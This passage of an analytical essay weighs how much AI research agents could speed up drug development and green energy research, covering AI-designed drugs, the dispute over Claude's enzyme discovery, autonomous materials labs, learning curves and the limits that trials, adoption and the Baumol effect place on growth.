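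Meanwhile, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and new methods let a chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. Scannell and colleagues offered several reasons why these better tools did not produce more drugs. A new drug has to improve on every older one, and many of those are now cheap. Regulators raised their standards after safety disasters and seldom lowered them. Companies also came to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, which is much faster than older tests in live animals but may be worse at predicting what a drug does in a patient.

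The decline stopped around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that approvals per dollar had risen since then. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 21 new drugs through its main drug centre in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases or cancers, for which regulators often accept smaller trials, so the count exaggerates the improvement in medicine. But companies also got better at choosing targets. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked the drug's target to the disease.

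This history suggests that AI will do more for drug development by predicting what happens in patients than by producing more molecules.

### What faster discovery would change

Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven years to test in trials. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, discovery takes six months and the whole process takes seven and a half years instead of twelve, a speedup of only 1.6 times. Even instant discovery would leave the seven years of trials. This is the bottleneck problem from the task model, but it is harder to relieve here because reassigning chemists to the trials doesn't shorten a year of treatment.

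The delay matters most when one generation of drugs depends on what doctors learned from the previous one. Three such generations would take 22.5 years instead of 36.

The number of new drugs approved per year doesn't depend on how long each trial lasts. If 100 drugs enter trials every year and 8% succeed, eight drugs come out every year, whether the trials last seven years or fourteen. Doubling the number that enter would give 16, and doubling the success rate as well would give 32. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of new drugs per year without shortening trials. With seven-year trials, the first extra approvals would still take seven years to arrive, and twice as many trials would need twice as many patients, doctors and hospitals.

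They would also cost more. Paul and colleagues' figures can be used to calculate how many more drugs AI could deliver from the same research budget if the cost of each trial stayed the same.

| Improvement | Cost per approved drug | Drugs from the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | $873 million | 1 |
| Discovery and animal tests cost nothing | $592 million | 1.5 times |
| Phase II success doubles to 68% | $576 million | 1.5 times |
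| Both | $436 million | 2 times |
| Discovery and animal tests cost nothing, and no drug fails | $245 million | 3.6 times |

Doubling the success rate in phase II would save slightly more money than making all the work before trials free. Even with perfect prediction and free discovery, the number of drugs would grow less than fourfold. Explosive growth requires progress 15 times faster. Even with every possible gain in discovery, medicine could match that only if trials became much cheaper or the budget grew at least fourfold.

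### AI-designed drugs in patients

The best case to follow is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. AI identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and generated the molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for the final animal tests. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* notes that both the 18 months and a reported cost of about $150,000 are the industry's own numbers, so they need some caution.

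*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the drug's first results in patients, following a phase I trial in 78 healthy people. Doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The patients kept taking their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The trial measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports a fall of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Rates of side effects were similar in all the groups, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

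An improvement is encouraging in a disease that usually only gets worse. But the trial mainly tested safety, and each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

The phase III trial should provide much better evidence. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks with either the drug or a placebo. The trial will run at 47 Chinese centres and compare how quickly patients' lung capacity declines, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Doctors gave the first dose in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase III "under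 favorable conditions".

Insilico named its candidate in February 2021, so approval would come about nine years later at best. Including the 18 months of discovery, the whole project would take 10 to 11 years. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) gives the usual range as 10–15 years. AI may have saved Insilico 1.5 to 3.5 years at the start, but people still had to make and test the molecules and run the trials, and those steps took most of the time.

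In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early results and found that 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded in phase I, a far higher share than usual. In phase II, only four of ten had succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. The phase II figure could easily change because it covers so few drugs, but the pattern suggests that AI has become good at designing safe molecules sooner than at predicting which targets will help patients.

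In 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels when longer follow-up did not confirm the early improvement. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's account of its phase II trial on Springer Nature Communities, acknowledged that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib did succeed in phase III later in 2025, but it came from a computing platform that relies heavily on simulated physics, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition.

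### Agents that propose and test ideas

Rentosertib came from specialised software that people operated. In newer systems, language models also decide what to investigate. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, described one such system in *Robin* (2025). Robin's agents read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris. They then suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the data before proposing a follow-up experiment and more drugs. The best result came from ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

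Robin did most of the reasoning in this cycle, while people chose the disease and did all the laboratory work. The result applies only to cells in a dish, and ripasudil would still need trials in patients with macular degeneration. Its record as an approved drug might shorten the safety testing.

*Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Juraj Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, whose agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. The system proposed existing drugs for a form of leukaemia. Experts chose which ones to test, and several slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. In another test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, it suggested the explanation that his team had taken years to reach and had not yet published. The system still had to combine the pieces,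 but it had access to a 2023 paper in which the team had published an important part of the answer.

### The dispute over Claude's enzyme

A similar question about originality became a public dispute in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found a previously unknown biological system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system combines an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

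In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that ordinary software finds only the features it was built to look for, so experts have to check the results for anything odd. The team wanted to know whether Claude could do that checking. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, examined about 3,500 and selected 20. One agent noticed the tandem repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Experiments by Anthropic's scientists then showed that cells turn the repeats into a set of short RNAs.

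Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) describes messages and other records that support his account of the work. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript about the system. Both groups had drawn on the same 2022 experiment. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

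Mestre does not claim to know that his work reached the model. He told CNN, in a story republished by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he thinks it more plausible that people contributed more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Some evidence supports this. The scientists chose the enzyme family and gave the agents five examples, and four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, as Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas points out. Part of the system was also already public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had described such an enzyme in one virus, beside an unexplained stretch of DNA.

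Anthropic could settle much of this by letting outsiders examine the prompts, the agents' full records and the training data. For now, the evidence supports the claim that Claude picked out an odd pattern in a vast amount of data. It does not establish that nobody had found the pattern before or that Claude needed little human help.

Who found the system first doesn't affect how much agents could speed up biology. Anthropic says the agents took less than a day to do an analysis that would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But more than a month after the announcement, Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. The history of CRISPR supports his view, since scientists first noticed its repeats in 1987 but didn't turn it into a gene-editing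 tool until 2012.

Claude has had clearer success in designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and can serve as starting points for drugs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of its models designed binders with little human involvement after the first instructions, and more than 20% of the designs attached to their targets. The success rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, and at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. Many of these targets are standard and well studied, and a binder still has to go through every later stage in the table.

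### Who does the laboratory work

In all these projects, people carried out the experiments. Robots can take over some of that work when an experiment repeats the same few movements. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described connecting the model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein in a mixture taken from cells rather than in living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch.

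After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the protein cost 40% less than the best published figure. People still prepared and loaded the ingredients and helped improve the procedures. The experiment was also well suited to automation, because each test was small and quick, and a machine could measure the result by how brightly the protein glowed. OpenAI and Ginkgo showed the saving for only one protein, so it may not apply to others. But cheaper laboratory ingredients need no clinical trial, so such improvements can spread far faster than a new drug.

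Much of biology requires less predictable handling. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

An agent could instead direct a person, but the best test of that found no clear benefit. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard virology tasks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

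The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Because so few people finished the whole series, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, and a trained technician would probably follow an agent's instructions better than a novice. Still, good written advice was not enough to make up for a lack of practice.

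An agent would need much more than a laboratory to run a drug programme from start to finish. It would have to choose a disease and a target using evidence from people, since a target that works in mice often fails in patients. It would have to arrange for factories to make the drug to medical standards and find hospitals willing to run the trials. Ethics committees would have to approve the plans, patients would have to agree to take part, and doctors would have to look after them. The agent would need to recognise dangerous side effects quickly and abandon a drug, even after years of spending, if the evidence no longer supported it. A company would also have to be legally responsible for all of this.

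Agents already help with the paperwork of drug development. Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the preparation of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, according to the announcement that Buntz reports. Even if this let a drug's development finish a full ten weeks sooner, it would shorten a twelve-year project by less than 2%. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's work in the life sciences, advised companies not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the FDA on its own, R&D World reports.

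### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei nevertheless expects AI to transform medicine quickly. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could bring 50–100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is describing systems that design experiments and direct laboratories as well as analyse data.

He argues that a few discoveries, such as gene editing and new kinds of microscope, drive a large share of progress in biology. The same scientists often make several of them, which suggests that talent is scarce. Some also came long after they became possible, and CRISPR is his main example. If millions of very capable AI researchers could find such tools ten times as often, the tools would speed up everything biologists do with them.

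Amodei accepts that cells grow at their own pace and that clinical trials take time. He thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs work poorly, so it takes many patients to detect a small benefit. He is right about the number of patients, which falls with the square of the effect. If one drug needs a trial of 320 people, a drug with twice the benefit needs about 80. Covid-19 vaccines show how fast development can be when a treatment works very well. The first received authorisation eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic code, partly because companies overlapped stages they normally complete one at a time.

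But a larger effect does not always shorten a trial. Vaccine trials finished quickly because thousands of people were catching the virus every day. A trial for a lung disease that progresses over years has to follow patients long enough to see a difference, and a trial of a treatment for ageing might take decades unless regulators accept an early sign, such as a blood test result, in place of longer life. If trials and review take seven years, only drugs that enter trials in the first three years of Amodei's decade can reach patients before it ends, and those drugs would have to come from the earliest and least capable AI researchers.

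Poor models of disease are an even harder problem. Much of the data AI can use to learn how drugs work comes from cells and animals. Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the results in patients by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. An AI system that searched faster with a bad test would mostly find more drugs that fail in phase II.

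The same calculation is also a reason for hope, because a modest improvement in prediction would be extremely valuable. AI could improve predictions by combining genetic data from millions of people or by designing laboratory tissues that behave more like human organs. Checking those predictions would require results from more patients, so the improvement would partly depend on trials.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has a more modest goal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Anthropic's head of life sciences partnerships hopes that agents will clear the backlogs of analysis and coordination that can make projects take years. That seems achievable with systems much like today's. If robots improve along with AI, biological discoveries could increase tenfold within a decade. Approved treatments are much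 less likely to increase that much in the same period, because countries would have to change how they pay for, run and regulate trials.

### Health and measured output

Even a century of medical progress compressed into a decade would improve people's well-being far more than it would raise economic output. Suppose that over ten years new treatments let the workforce get 10% more done, because people were ill less often and worked better when well. Output would rise by about 6% at first, and by a total of 10% once firms had added equipment to match. That would add about one percentage point to annual growth for a decade. An economy growing 30% a year would gain 10% every four to five months.

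Longer lives would have a larger effect, but a slow one. If people stayed healthy enough to work for 80 years instead of 40, and the number of births did not change, the workforce would double over 40 years, adding less than two percentage points to annual growth.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether even large improvements in health raise incomes. In *Disease and Development* (2007), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson studied the spread of antibiotics, vaccines and insecticides from the 1940s. Life expectancy rose most in the countries that had suffered most from the diseases these prevented or treated. Their populations grew faster as a result, but their output per person did not. David Bloom and other economists replied that the study had not properly allowed for how unhealthy those countries were to begin with, and that better health does raise incomes.

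Longer life is worth far more to people than it adds to measured output. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) that gains in life expectancy between 1970 and 2000 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year to Americans, or roughly half of the country's average annual output over the period. They based this on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Almost none of that value appears in measured output, which includes what hospitals and drug companies produce but not the extra years of life.

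## Green energy research

Cheaper energy would raise measured output more directly than better health would, because nearly every business buys energy. The cost of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries can fall through research and development (better materials and designs), economies of scale (bigger factories and bulk buying) or learning by doing (people getting better at work they repeat). An agent that runs research projects would mostly improve materials and designs, so past cost reductions from research and development give some idea of how much it could do.

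### The learning curve

Many products get cheaper by a regular percentage each time the total ever produced doubles. This pattern is the learning curve:

cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−w)

N is the number of units produced so far, and w measures how quickly the cost falls. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), early studies suggested that costs fall 20% each time N doubles, which makes w about one-third. Those studies almost certainly relied on a biased sample, but solar panels fit the rule. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put the fall in panel costs at about 20% per doubling since the 1970s.

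| Doublings | Total produced (today = 1) | Unit cost (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 | 51 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

A tenfold fall in cost therefore takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in total production, which is much easier for a new product than for an established one. By the end of 2024 the world had installed about 2.2 million megawatts of solar panels. A thousand times as many would supply more than ten times all the energy people now use. Unless the economy becomes far larger than today's, another tenfold fall in cost would have to come mostly from better designs.

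Some technologies barely get cheaper as companies build more of them. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes a loop in which subsidies make a new technology cheaper, demand rises, and larger production lowers the unit cost. This happened with solar power but not with nuclear power. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) summarises a review of 67 studies in which Samadi found that costs tend to fall faster for small, simple products. Companies build few large power stations, so they have fewer chances to improve how they build them.

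The curve also includes cost reductions that production didn't cause, because companies were spending more on research and building bigger factories while they made more panels. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* cites an analysis by Louwen and van Sark that allowed for other influences, which lowered the estimated cost reduction per doubling of total production from 21% to 15.6%. At that rate, a tenfold fall in cost would take almost 14 doublings, or a 12,000-fold increase in total production.

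### What made panels and batteries cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues separated these causes by writing an equation for the cost of a panel in terms of its efficiency, the silicon it uses, the size of the factory and several other quantities. They calculated how much each change had contributed to the fall in cost. Between 1980 and 2012, the cost per watt fell from $29.07 to $1.08 in 2015 dollars. Typical efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2%, silicon wafers became less than half as thick, and the typical factory's annual output rose from one megawatt of panels to 1,000.

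*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applied the same method to cylindrical battery cells. It estimated that one kilowatt-hour of storage cost $810 in the late 1990s and $210 in the early 2010s. Both studies count a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line.

| Share of the fall in cost | Solar panels, 1980–2001 | Solar panels, 2001–2012 | Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
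|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 61% | 43% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 46% | 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 14% |

The solar percentages are sums of the contributions that Kavlak and colleagues assign to each cause. In their summary, they describe scale after 2001 as "approaching R&D in importance", but the sums put it slightly ahead. The difference is too small to matter, because they lacked better information and so split the savings on glass, metal pastes and similar materials evenly between research and scale.

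Research accounts for 59% of the fall in solar costs if every dollar is weighted equally, but almost $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. If equal percentage falls are weighted equally instead, research accounts for about 54% and scale for 30%, the same as for batteries.

These shares suggest how much an agent that could only do research could have achieved. If research had been the only source of savings, panels would have become about six times cheaper instead of 27 times, and battery cells about two times cheaper instead of almost four times.

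Even that may overstate what an agent could have done, because research and production helped each other. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to create a market for solar power caused about 60% of its fall in cost, partly by encouraging companies to do research. Up to 23% came from outside the solar industry, for example from chip makers who had learned to grow and slice silicon crystals. An agent working only at a computer also could not have run the experimental production lines.

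Batteries are a more encouraging case. According to Ziegler and colleagues, chemistry and materials science made up over 90% of research's contribution to lower costs. A cell of the same size came to hold almost twice as much charge, which spread the cost of the other parts over more energy. MIT News reported that much of the research investment came after lithium-ion batteries were already on sale, when some analysts might have expected research to matter less. Better AI for chemistry would therefore apply to the largest past source of savings.

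### From predicted crystals to real powders

The best-known attempt to speed up materials research is Google DeepMind's GNoME, which predicts whether a crystal will be stable. A crystal is stable if no combination of other materials made of the same atoms has lower energy. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) reports that GNoME started from about 48,000 known stable crystals and found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with those. Many of the new structures were less stable than other new ones, and excluding them left 380,000, according to Merchant and Cubuk's *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023).

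Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted to be stable, or about one in 500. This is evidence that the predictions can be right, but not that GNoME produced anything useful. A battery maker also needs to know how to make a crystal, how well it conducts, what it costs and how long it lasts.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that was given a list of predicted compounds to make. Software trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Other software inferred what the robots had made and, if less than half of a sample was the target compound, chose another recipe.

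The A-Lab made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days, according to the corrected paper. Only 30% of its 353 recipes worked, and many of the samples contained large amounts of other substances. Eleven of the 17 compounds it failed to make involved reactions that were too slow. People made two of those 11 by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, steps that were not among the options available to the A-Lab's software.

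The original paper claimed 41 new compounds. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined those and two more that the original team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They thought two-thirds were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted.

This can happen, for example, with mixed sodium and potassium chloride, in which the two metals can occupy the same positions in the crystal at random. A database that contains only ordered crystals may list a version with the metals in a regular pattern as a separate, undiscovered material. If a robot then makes the ordinary disordered salt, software can mistake it for the new material, especially when the two elements scatter X-rays similarly. Leeman and colleagues stress that a chemist has to rule out known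 materials as well as check that the data fit the intended one.

Szymanski and colleagues explained in their *Author Correction* (2026) that "new" meant new to the A-Lab's software and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound from the successes because it was in the training data. After checking the X-ray data by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 but could not settle the other four. They count disordered versions of a target as successes, so the robots could have made most of their targets without discovering anything. The study identified the powders but did not test them in a battery or solar cell.

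In November 2024, an MIT doctoral student posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely discussed paper that appeared to show that AI greatly increased discoveries by materials scientists at a large company. MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper is therefore not evidence for or against AI's usefulness in research.

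### Batteries, solar cells and fusion

Smaller projects have come closer to producing working devices. In 2025 Chibueze Amanchukwu's group at the University of Chicago searched a million possible battery solvents with an AI model that began with only 58 measurements. The researchers tested its suggestions in battery cells and fed the results back into the model. They found four solvents that performed about as well as the best existing ones, though only in small laboratory cells.

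AI can also shorten durability testing. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Jiawei Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted how many charging cycles new battery designs would last, without running each one until it wore out. The error was about 7% on a set of 123 large cells, and they estimated that the method would save 98% of the testing time. If it works for other designs, it would relieve one of the worst bottlenecks in battery research. But a new chemistry may fail in a way that earlier cells did not, and only a long test would reveal it.

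Much solar research concerns perovskites, crystals that are cheap to make but degrade faster than silicon. Jianchang Wu and colleagues reported in December 2024 that AI had helped them choose molecules for one layer of a perovskite cell from a million candidates. After about 150 experiments, they had raised the cell's efficiency by roughly two percentage points, to 26.2%. In 2025, researchers at MIT described a robot that takes more than 125 measurements an hour of how perovskite films respond to light. Both projects speed up laboratory work, but neither produced a panel that could last 25 years on a roof.

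In fusion research, AI helps operate the reactor itself. Many experimental reactors hold plasma, a very hot gas, in place with magnets that need constant adjustment. In 2022, DeepMind and Swiss physicists used AI to control the magnets of a real reactor. Two years later, a Princeton-led team used AI at a reactor in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. In October 2025, DeepMind and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced they would work together on SPARC, a reactor the company was still building.

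These control systems have worked on real machines, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. A commercial plant would also need materials that survive years of radiation, a supply of fuel and a way to turn the heat into affordable power. Better control would make experiments more productive, but developers would still need to build a series of expensive reactors.

### After the discovery

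An agent running a whole energy project would have to wait for tests even if it found a good material on the first day. If a battery cell takes four hours per charge and discharge, 1,000 cycles take about five and a half months, nearly all the time allowed in the cold-weather battery project. Solar panels commonly carry a 25-year guarantee. One standard test keeps them hot and damp for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, but passing it does not prove that they will last for decades outdoors.

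The agent would then need a pilot plant, a small factory for testing whether the process works outside the laboratory. Ziegler and colleagues note that pilot production lines differ considerably from full-scale ones, so results from a pilot plant do not always carry over to full production. The agent would have to commission equipment, find out why cells fail, and persuade a company to risk a large investment before the long tests are finished.

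Suppliers can cause years of delay. Kavlak and colleagues report that the solar industry began to use more purified silicon than the chip industry around 2006, and that silicon prices surged until producers had expanded their plants. Most cobalt is a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so higher demand from battery makers may do little to increase the supply. A capable agent might foresee a shortage and design around it, as chemists did when they replaced some of the cobalt in batteries with nickel, manganese and aluminium. Such substitutions are easier when the new material fits existing cells and machines. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this compatibility may be one reason lithium-ion batteries improved so quickly.

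Finally, somebody has to install the product. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks requests to connect to the American grid, counted about 2,300 gigawatts of power plants and storage waiting at the end of 2024, well above the total capacity of the country's operating power plants. Only about 13% of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024. Many applications are speculative, so the queue overstates how much developers would build, but successful projects often wait several years too.

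AI could much more quickly prepare permit applications and do some of the engineering studies that delay grid connections. It would have less effect on local opposition, transformer shortages and the time needed to build power lines. None of these problems requires a scientific discovery.

### What cheaper energy adds to output

Suppose energy makes up 6% of all costs, close to its usual share of spending in the United States. If its price halves and people keep using the same amount, they save 3% of costs. Spending that money on other inputs lets the economy produce about 3% more. This gain happens only once, so growth then returns to its old rate.

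The gain is larger if businesses replace other inputs with the cheaper energy. The size of this extra gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when energy cannot replace other inputs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Price halves | Price falls by 90% | Energy is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 8.7% | 13% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 15% | No limit |

If the elasticity is 1, the price of energy would have to fall to about a fifth of its current level to add ten percentage points to growth in one year. Adding another ten points the next year would require a second fivefold fall, to about 1/25 of the current price. If the elasticity is zero, even free energy would not add ten points. Extra investment would increase these gains over time, by about half in the standard growth model, but would not turn a one-time gain into lasting growth.

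Discoveries in solar research would also have to be very large to halve the price of energy. Panels are only part of the cost of solar power, which also includes frames, wiring, land, labour and the grid. If panels were a quarter of the cost of a solar farm, free panels would make the farm only 25% cheaper. Better efficiency also reduces some of the other costs, since a farm with more efficient panels needs fewer frames and less land for the same power.

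### New uses and more compute

This calculation covers only what people already do with energy. Very cheap power could make it worthwhile to desalinate seawater on a huge scale, make fuel from air and water, or recycle materials that now go to waste. These uses account for almost no spending today because they cost too much, so current spending is a poor measure of their eventual value.

Factory electrification shows that these indirect effects can be large but can take a long time. The economic historian Paul David described how American factories at first just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains in productivity came decades later, after factories put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the work. AI might help companies find such changes sooner, but they would still have to rebuild their factories.

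The strongest link between energy and explosive growth is probably compute. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, growing almost 15% a year. If their use instead grew by 30% a year from 2024, data centres would need about as much electricity by 2040 as the whole world used in 2024. Chips that do more computing with the same power would delay this.

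How soon electricity is available matters more here than its price. An AI chip might cost $30,000 and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, running it for four years costs about $2,900, a tenth of its price. Halving the price of power would therefore cut the combined cost by less than 5%. But if the chip can't be connected to power for four years, it may be obsolete before it is used.

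Faster ways to supply power would therefore be worth much more to AI companies than you would expect from their electricity bills. Solar panels and batteries beside a data centre can avoid part of the queue for a grid connection, and better batteries would make that cheaper. With power sooner, companies could use more compute to run more AI researchers and more of their experiments, so progress in energy could speed up progress in AI. This speed-up would depend on construction as much as on research.

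The rest of the economy would need more energy too. If output grew by 30% a year, it would be almost 14 times as large after ten years. Even if energy use per unit of output fell by 2% a year, total energy use would rise more than elevenfold. Solar generation has recently doubled about every three years, a rate that would increase it about tenfold in a decade, but in 2024 it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity.

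If panels supplied most of that extra energy, their total production would have to rise several hundredfold. If the old learning curve still held, this would cut their cost by more than 80%. Explosive growth could therefore make energy much cheaper, although cheaper energy alone could not cause such growth.

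## From faster research to economic growth

A discovery raises output only after a company develops it into a product, customers buy equipment that uses it, and people change how they work. If all that goes well, the product's price falls, and the technology may then matter less to growth than its inventors expected.

Suppose an agent designs a robot that halves the cost of moving goods around warehouses, which makes up 4% of the economy's costs. Once every warehouse has the robot, the economy saves 2% of its costs. But engineers need two years to develop it, and if warehouses replace their equipment every ten years, only a tenth of them buy it each year. The robot therefore adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth for a decade and nothing after that. To improve technology by 20% a year, the pace that explosive growth requires, an economy would need to be adopting about a hundred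 changes of this size at once. Automated research might supply that many, but each would still take twelve years from design to full adoption.

In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham argues that slow adoption would only postpone fast growth. He imagines AI that can do everything people can, including physical work through robots, so that potential output doubles every year. Firms adopt it so slowly that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap with potential output each year, but actual output still more than doubles within five years because the gap widens so fast.

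The same rule gives a more gradual rise if growth in potential output jumps from 2% to 30% a year. Actual output then grows by 2.7% in the first year, 6% in the third, 11% in the fifth and 22% in the tenth, so explosive growth could look like an ordinary boom for several years.

But the rule assumes that firms keep closing 3.5% of the gap no matter how wide it gets. By the tenth year, they would have to absorb new methods worth more than a fifth of output annually. Factory owners took decades to reorganise their plants around electric motors, and AI would have to greatly speed up that kind of reorganisation.

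### Why cheaper things count for less

A government survey found that American families spent about 43% of their budgets on food in 1901. Americans now spend about 11% of their incomes on it. Farming became far more productive and incomes rose, but people didn't want to eat four times as much, so they spent the difference on other things. Halving the cost of food would have let people buy 27% more of everything in 1901, but only 6% more today. Harford (2025) concludes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that another doubling of farm productivity would barely register in the output statistics.

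Spending shifts towards whatever is hard to produce more efficiently. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, whose original example was a string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play a piece as they did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) finds that this shift was an important cause of the slowdown in American productivity growth after the Second World War.

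The effect could also slow an AI boom, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose productivity rises by 30% a year in half the economy and by 1% in the other half, and the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is 0.5.

| Years from the start | Productivity in the fast half (start = 1) | Its share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
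| 0 | 1 | 50% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 14 | 22% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 190 | 7% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 2% | 1.6% |

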